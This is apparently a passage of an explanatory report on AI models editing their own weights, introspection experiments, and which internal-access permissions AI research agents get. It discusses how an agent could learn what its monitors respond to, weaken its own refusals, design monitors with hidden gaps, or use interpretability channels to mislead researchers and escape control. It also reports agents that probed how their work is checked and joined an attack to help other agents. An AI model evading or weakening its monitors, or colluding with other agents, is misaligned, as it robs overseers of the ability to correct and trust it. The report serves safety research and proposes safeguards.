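| MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

According to Franzen, Astra took 20.3 hours to find this small edit, including 4.7 hours waiting for a service to come back. Astra used 50 requests to run the Qwen model, each of which could cover hundreds of examples.

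As with Fan and colleagues' best edit, most of the gain came from answers that the model now finished. Astra could not meaningfully improve the math performance of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely gets stuck in loops. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, relays the researchers' explanation that the edit could remove an obstacle to an ability the model already had but could not add a new ability.

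### How much the editors understood

Takehi and colleagues present the result as a model reading and writing weights natively. In other experiments, Astra did read raw weights as text, for example to name the game a small network had learned to play. But Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that Astra edited the Qwen model by writing Python programs. ZhiW (2026) reports in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the task description had also mentioned looping as a possible problem. ZhiW and three colleagues show that the edit is a form of steering whose strength depends on the model's current activations.

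Using a familiar method, Astra wrote short texts with and without repetition, compared the activations they produced, and reduced the weights that contributed to the difference. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) compares this to how hobbyists remove refusals, and argues that a competent human researcher would have done the same. Barry found that a standard optimization program could replace about eight hours of Astra's search with a few minutes of computing, while changing an eighth as many weights.

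That is a good argument against calling the edit superhuman. It matters less to the question of access, because a model that can do what a competent researcher does with weights is already useful to anyone who has them.

In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave the same task to Claude Opus 5.5, which raised the Qwen model's MATH-500 score from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1%. Claude chose a different fix, editing the model's last stage in ways that made its choice of words more random and changed how readily it wrote "Wait" or ended its reasoning. The added randomness alone gave about a third of the gain in mathematics and nearly all of the gain in following instructions. A user could get much the same effect by changing a setting, without access to the weights. Fan and colleagues had forbidden edits of this kind, which makes their smaller gain more informative.

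Control tests can show whether the chosen direction of an edit matters. In one experiment from *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026), a model solved 6 of 48 problems before an edit and 20 afterwards. Reversing the direction reduced the score to 0, while an equally strong edit in a random direction gave 10. The direction therefore seems to have mattered, although the test was small, with only 48 problems and one random direction.

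An edit can also work when the reason given for it is wrong. In *Self-WSP* (2026), a model raised its GSM8K score from 11.8% to 61.0% by editing its own weights. It said the edit undid a scaling by a certain number, but it had only just got that number by averaging the weights. Another edit in the study changed just 16 numbers, which set how quickly one linear-attention layer forgets, and raised the MATH-500 score from 7.0% to 24.2%. Fan and colleagues' best edit also made such layers forget faster, so both models may have found the same simple control by trial and error.

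*Self-WSP* also weakens two conclusions that Fan and colleagues' study might suggest. The model in *Self-WSP* started with scores as low as those of Qwen3.5-0.8B, so a model does not have to be good at mathematics to edit itself successfully. Continuing from edited versions brought further gains, up to 62.2% on GSM8K and 32.2% on MATH-500, so at least some improvements can accumulate.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit which improves a benchmark may come from search instead of understanding. The difference matters more to an auditor than to someone who only wants a better score, because a model that finds edits by testing them can detect only the effects it tests for.

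### Values and safeguards

Fan and colleagues told the model to improve its accuracy, and measured accuracy. They did not report whether the edited versions still refused harmful requests, answered honestly or pursued the same aims as before. An edit that raised the mathematics score but weakened refusals would have passed every check in the study. An edit could weaken refusals by accident, since the best one changed 48 of the model's 64 layers.

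The model measured a direction that separated finished answers from unfinished ones, and it might be able to measure one that separates requests it refuses from requests it answers. Nobody tested whether it could, whether it would do so if instructed, or whether it would ever change its own safeguards without being asked. It readily withdrew bad edits, which is encouraging, but it had been told to withdraw them and had no evident reason to keep them.

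The researchers limited how often the model could run itself, blocked training, checked its edits on problems it could not see, and decided whether anyone would use the result. Fan and colleagues recommend that people keep this control, with a safety evaluation and a person's approval before anyone uses a model that has edited itself. A developer can enforce that on its own servers. But the Qwen models are open, and each session behind the largest gains took a few hours on a single chip, so anyone with similar hardware could run such a session with other instructions and no checks.

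## AI research agents with tools for reading their own internals

AI agents do a growing share of the research at leading AI companies, and some use interpretability tools. They usually study other models. If an agent studies itself or the model that will replace it, what it learns could change how well people can monitor the agent. An agent acts as a defender when it uses the tools to find and repair faults, and would be an attacker if it used the same access to weaken oversight of itself.

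### How much research AI already does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies regularly publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee it, and how the companies divide their computing power. Soni (2026) reports the first figures in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from 1% in March, and took part in more than 90%, but did none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 agents ran on the company's main internal platform at any one time. These figures cover AI research in general, so they don't show how many of the agents work on interpretability or can read Claude's activations.

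METR spent 11 weeks examining whether this work speeds Anthropic up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models to be improving at about twice their earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning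 threshold for automated research.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the trend, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027. Most of the measured growth took place within five months, which is not much to extrapolate from. But companies already have to decide what their agents may do with a model's internals.

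### Four permissions

"Access to its own internals" can mean four different things:

| Permission | What safety research could gain | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reading its own activations | The agent can check its stated reasons against its internal states and report faults | The agent may learn what a monitor responds to |
| Writing to its own activations | The agent can test which internal states cause a behaviour | The agent could weaken its refusals while it works |
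| Changing its own weights | A repair lasts, and every copy can have it | So does a harmful change |
| Designing monitors for itself or a successor | People get more monitors, sooner | The agent may know of gaps that people don't |

A company can separately grant an agent permission to edit its activations, edit its weights, or design monitors. Edits to activations last only until the run ends, while edits to weights remain until someone reverses them. Designing a monitor may require no access to the agent's own activations, but it could do the most lasting damage because people would rely on the monitor to detect any other problems.

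Each permission a research agent could be given, except writing to its own activations, has some precedent. Claude-based auditors have used natural language autoencoders on another Claude model, AlphaEvolve has designed misuse probes for Gemini, and a Qwen model has rewritten its own weights. In each case, researchers chose the goal and checked the result.

An agent could receive its activations as data from software, as the Qwen model did, or it might be able to report on its internal states directly, without tools. If direct reports were reliable, safety researchers could learn about a model's internal states by asking it.

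### Asking Claude about injected concepts

Language models often write fluently about their own thoughts, but they may have learned to do so from human writing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested whether these reports depend on the model's internal states by inserting known concepts into Claude's activations and asking the model about them.

Lindsey recorded Claude's activation for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for the same request about other words to get a direction for "bread". The experiment used directions for 50 words, each made this way. Lindsey then told Claude that researchers might inject a thought into its activations, added one of these directions while it answered, and asked whether it noticed anything. An answer counted only if Claude reported the injection before mentioning the concept and then named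 the concept correctly. Otherwise, Claude could have inferred the injection from seeing that it kept writing about bread.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer (about two-thirds of the way through the model) and injection strength. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections also didn't make it answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards agreement does not explain the result.

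At those rates, a report of tampering is much more reliable than the absence of one. If someone altered Claude's activations in 50 of 100 conversations, Claude would report about ten of the alterations and raise few or no false alarms, but about 40 of the 90 or so conversations without a report would also have been altered. The true rate of false alarms may also be above zero, because a model that raised one in every 50 trials would still have about a 13% chance of raising none in 100 trials.

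Claude did much worse when Lindsey did not explain the experiment first, and an agent in ordinary use would have no such explanation. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Claude answered yes more often with an injection than without one (42% against 20%), but only two of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised what was happening.

In another experiment, Lindsey forced Claude to answer a question with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally called it an accident. When Lindsey added the direction for "bread" to the activations that came before the forced answer, Claude more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Claude's answers about its intentions depended on its earlier activations, which is evidence of real access to them. But anyone who can write to those activations can change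 what Claude reports about its intentions.

### Detecting a change without identifying it

Later studies reproduced the main effect in other models and narrowed down what it involves. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test on large open-weight models, which could detect that something was wrong even when they could not reliably say what. The models tended to guess common, concrete concepts. Lindsey had seen a hint of this when injecting random directions, which stand for no known concept. Claude reported a thought in nine of 100 trials, and the words it named followed no pattern.

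A report of this kind gives an investigator reason to examine the activations with other tools, but the model's explanation of the cause may be invented.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, traced detection to a computation spread over several directions and found that the ability comes from post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Removing refusal directions improved detection by about 50%, and adding a trained steering vector improved it by about 75%. Models can therefore detect more than they normally report, and future models may do so much more reliably.

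Removing refusals can improve an agent's reports about itself, so safety researchers may have to choose between better reports and keeping a safeguard. An agent that wanted better reports could also have an honest reason to switch off one of its own safeguards. Researchers can avoid this by running such tests on a separate copy that has no tools and no task except answering the questions.

### Adapters that help a model describe its activations

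Models describe activations better with the help of a small trained adapter. Without one, a model that receives an activation in place of a word describes it unreliably, partly because activations are not on the same scale as the vectors that normally represent words. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, trained adapters that convert activations into such vectors without changing the model.

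The simplest adapter multiplies the activation h by a learned number α and adds a learned vector b:

f(h) = αh + b

If h is (0.6, 0, 0.8), α is 2 and b is (1, −1, 0.5), the model receives (2.2, −1, 2.1) in place of the word. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, the whole adapter has 4,097 numbers. Pepper and colleagues trained it on directions that already had labels, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder, adjusting α and b to make the model more likely to produce the right label.

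In one test, the model had to describe directions for Wikipedia topics that the adapter had not seen in training. A description counted as a success if the correct topic was its closest match. The best adapter, a larger one with nearly 17 million parameters, succeeded 94% of the time, compared with about 1% without training. The simple adapter reached 79% and worked better on other kinds of direction.

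The results for sparse autoencoder features were more mixed. On a 70-billion-weight Llama model, the researchers had a model write new text from each description and checked whether the text activated the feature. Text written from the descriptions did so 70% of the time, compared with 50% for text written from the labels used in training. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, the descriptions were no better than existing labels for identifying which texts activated a feature.

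Adding b accounted for about 85% of the improvement during training on these features. Because b is the same for every activation, it carries no information about any particular one. It seems mainly to get the model to produce the right sort of description, while the activation supplies the topic. A fluent description is therefore weak evidence that the model has extracted much information from the activation.

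An agent with read access could train such an adapter with little compute, and Pepper and colleagues found that self-description improved with model size. But a different model can also read the agent's activations. Small separate readers have worked well on larger models, which gives companies a good reason to assign the reading to a different model.

### Regulating an internal quantity from a score

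A model's ability to control its activations is more worrying than its ability to read them, because monitors that read activations would be less trustworthy if the model could adjust them at will. Lindsey found that Claude has some simple control of this kind. When Claude was told to think about aquariums while copying out a sentence, its activations contained more of the "aquariums" direction than when it was told not to think about them. However, the prompt named the concept, so Claude did not have to discover anything about its own internals.

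Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues removed that help in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026). They adapted a method from neuroscience in which people try to enlarge a circle on a screen without knowing that its size depends on their brain activity. Over many attempts, some learn to produce the activity that enlarges the circle.

In the version for language models, the model had to write the same sentence on every turn and try to raise a score. A probe read the model's activations and estimated the probability of a property such as positive sentiment. The researchers converted this probability into a score from 0 to 100, so 0.63 became 63. In a second condition they reversed the scale, so 0.63 became 37, and in a third the score was random. Nothing in the conversation revealed what the score measured. A model that could regulate the property would raise it under the normal scale and lower it under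 the reversed one.

Aoki and colleagues ran 50 turns per session with four open-weight models of 8 to 70 billion weights, using probes for sentiment, moral acceptability and truth at five depths. Half of their 120 comparisons used the probe's output, and half used the model's own answer when asked to classify the sentence. In 45 of the 120, the difference between normal and reversed scoring was statistically significant and in the expected direction, but all the effects were small. They were also patchy:

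| Part of the experiment | Significant comparisons |
|---|---|
| Sentiment | 24 of 40 |
| Moral acceptability | 13 of 40 |
| Truth | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3 8B, all properties | 19 of 30 |
| Qwen3 32B, all properties | 6 of 30 |

At the middle layer, sentiment became more positive over the session in all three conditions, including the one with random scores, so much of the change did not come from the feedback. The larger Qwen model did worse than the smaller one, so the results do not show that control increases with size.

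An earlier study by Ji-An and colleagues reported that models could control their activations in response to feedback. Aoki and colleagues point out that the models in that study saw example sentences with their labels. Anyone reading those examples could have worked out what to do. For instance, a model that had seen kind sentences labelled 1 and cruel ones labelled 0 could plan another sentence that was kind, and its activations would change as a side effect.

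The negative result is reassuring about these four models but is limited evidence about others. The test by Aoki and colleagues could demonstrate the ability but could not rule it out. The probes averaged only 73.1% accuracy, which made the scores noisy. All the models were also much weaker than the ones that now do research at Anthropic. The same experiment on a leading model would be more informative, and the model's developer could run it easily.

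A research agent might not need any of these introspective abilities. If it were allowed to run code on its own activations, it could study them like any other data. Weak introspection is therefore a poor reason to think it is safe to give an agent powerful tools.

### The concern about an interpretability channel

One reader who replied to Hobbhahn's essay on the defender's advantage warned that the AI under study might benefit from the tools. The reader described an interpretability tool as a channel that carries information from the AI to people. A highly capable AI with harmful aims could use that channel to manipulate the researchers, perhaps to escape their control. The reader compared publishing a tool to handing an opponent the "battle plan", because the AI would probably have learned from the internet how the tool works and what researchers expect to see.

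The reader did not oppose all interpretability, and favoured tools that give people a lot of insight for the amount of information they pass on. The reader also recommended keeping research in an encrypted or isolated library, and thought a tool was most likely to backfire when it gives little insight, the AI is very capable, and the computers containing the AI are poorly secured. A second reader noticed that the two sides had different worries, since Hobbhahn was discussing whether interpretability would speed up AI development.

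The danger would require an AI with harmful aims, knowledge of the tool and some way to influence its readings, as well as people who acted on those readings without checking them. The evidence for these conditions is uneven. Current models clearly have knowledge of published methods, because they can write the code for them. Agents have also tried to learn how people check their work, as OpenAI's did in the attack on Hugging Face. But the introspection, adapter and neurofeedback studies contain no case of a model using knowledge of its internals to mislead researchers, and models in the neurofeedback study had little ability to influence a reading when given only a score.

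The lack of cases is only modestly reassuring, because few researchers have tested capable agents that had both the tools and a reason to misuse them, and a successful deception might go unnoticed. The argument justifies limiting what an agent can learn about its own monitors, but not keeping agents away from interpretability altogether.

Isolating the research would also prevent outsiders from checking it, and an agent good enough to exploit a method might well be able to reinvent it. It makes more sense to keep the details of particular monitors secret, as with people who steal model weights.

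Keeping agents out of safety research could also be dangerous. If AI makes models improve twice as fast while people study their faults at the old pace, the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them will grow. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the home page of its interpretability research, already listed work on agents that use interpretability tools to perform safety audits in July 2025. Such agents can run many investigations at once, which helps when individual investigations often fail.

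Agents may shift the balance of research towards safety. Soni reports that safety work took up roughly 6% of Anthropic's research computing in a sample week in July 2026, but the share was 12% in research that AI carried out itself. Anthropic considers these figures conservative because it classed work as capabilities research when it served safety and capabilities equally. The figures measure effort, not how much safer the models became.

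### Limiting an agent's access

The most useful precaution is to have agents study a model other than the one they are built on. An agent can then do its work without learning anything directly about its own monitor, and its edits don't change its own reasoning. This restriction has little downside when the aim is to develop methods or look for faults in a new release.

Separation is weaker if the two models are closely related. Natural language autoencoders seem to transfer well between versions of the same model, and knowledge about a monitor might transfer too. Using an unrelated model avoids some of this transfer, but it does not guarantee that the agent will judge impartially, since some of OpenAI's agents said they had joined the attack to help other agents.

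When researchers do need an agent to study itself, they can start with read-only access, which prevents the agent from steering itself. The agent poses the same risk to hidden monitors as outside users do, so the company should limit it to approved texts and keep live monitors' scores out of its reach.

Withholding a monitor from an agent means keeping the agent from reading the monitor's parameters, thresholds and test examples. With 30,000 agents on one platform, a company has to enforce this through file permissions and separate accounts, because an agent could easily break an instruction not to look by accident. The company also loses the agent's help with finding bugs in the monitor.

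A company can recover some of that help by splitting the work. One agent proposes a design, a different model or a person trains the final version on private examples, and people test it on cases the designer has never seen. Testing on unseen cases exposed two useless edits in Fan and colleagues' study of the Qwen model. For a monitor, the test cases should include kinds of misconduct that the designer was not told to detect. Splitting the work is most important when the monitor will watch the designer or its successor.

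Weight changes are rare and important enough for a person to approve each one, but people could not approve everything an agent does. Anthropic says it screens every action before an agent carries it out, and that in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. That is roughly 700 blocked actions a day out of more than 30 million, few enough for a team to review.

A person's approval adds little if the person can't judge the change. The Qwen model's best edit altered 48 layers, and the model's explanation of why it worked was a guess. Before approving such an edit, a reviewer needs tests of refusals and honesty, as well as of the skill the edit was meant to improve. The agent that proposed the edit should not choose or grade those tests. The developer should also keep the old weights so it can undo the change.

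Outsiders currently have to rely on a company's own account of which permissions its agents have. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The evaluators could then compare the written rules with the permissions set on the servers, and try the forbidden operations from an agent's account.
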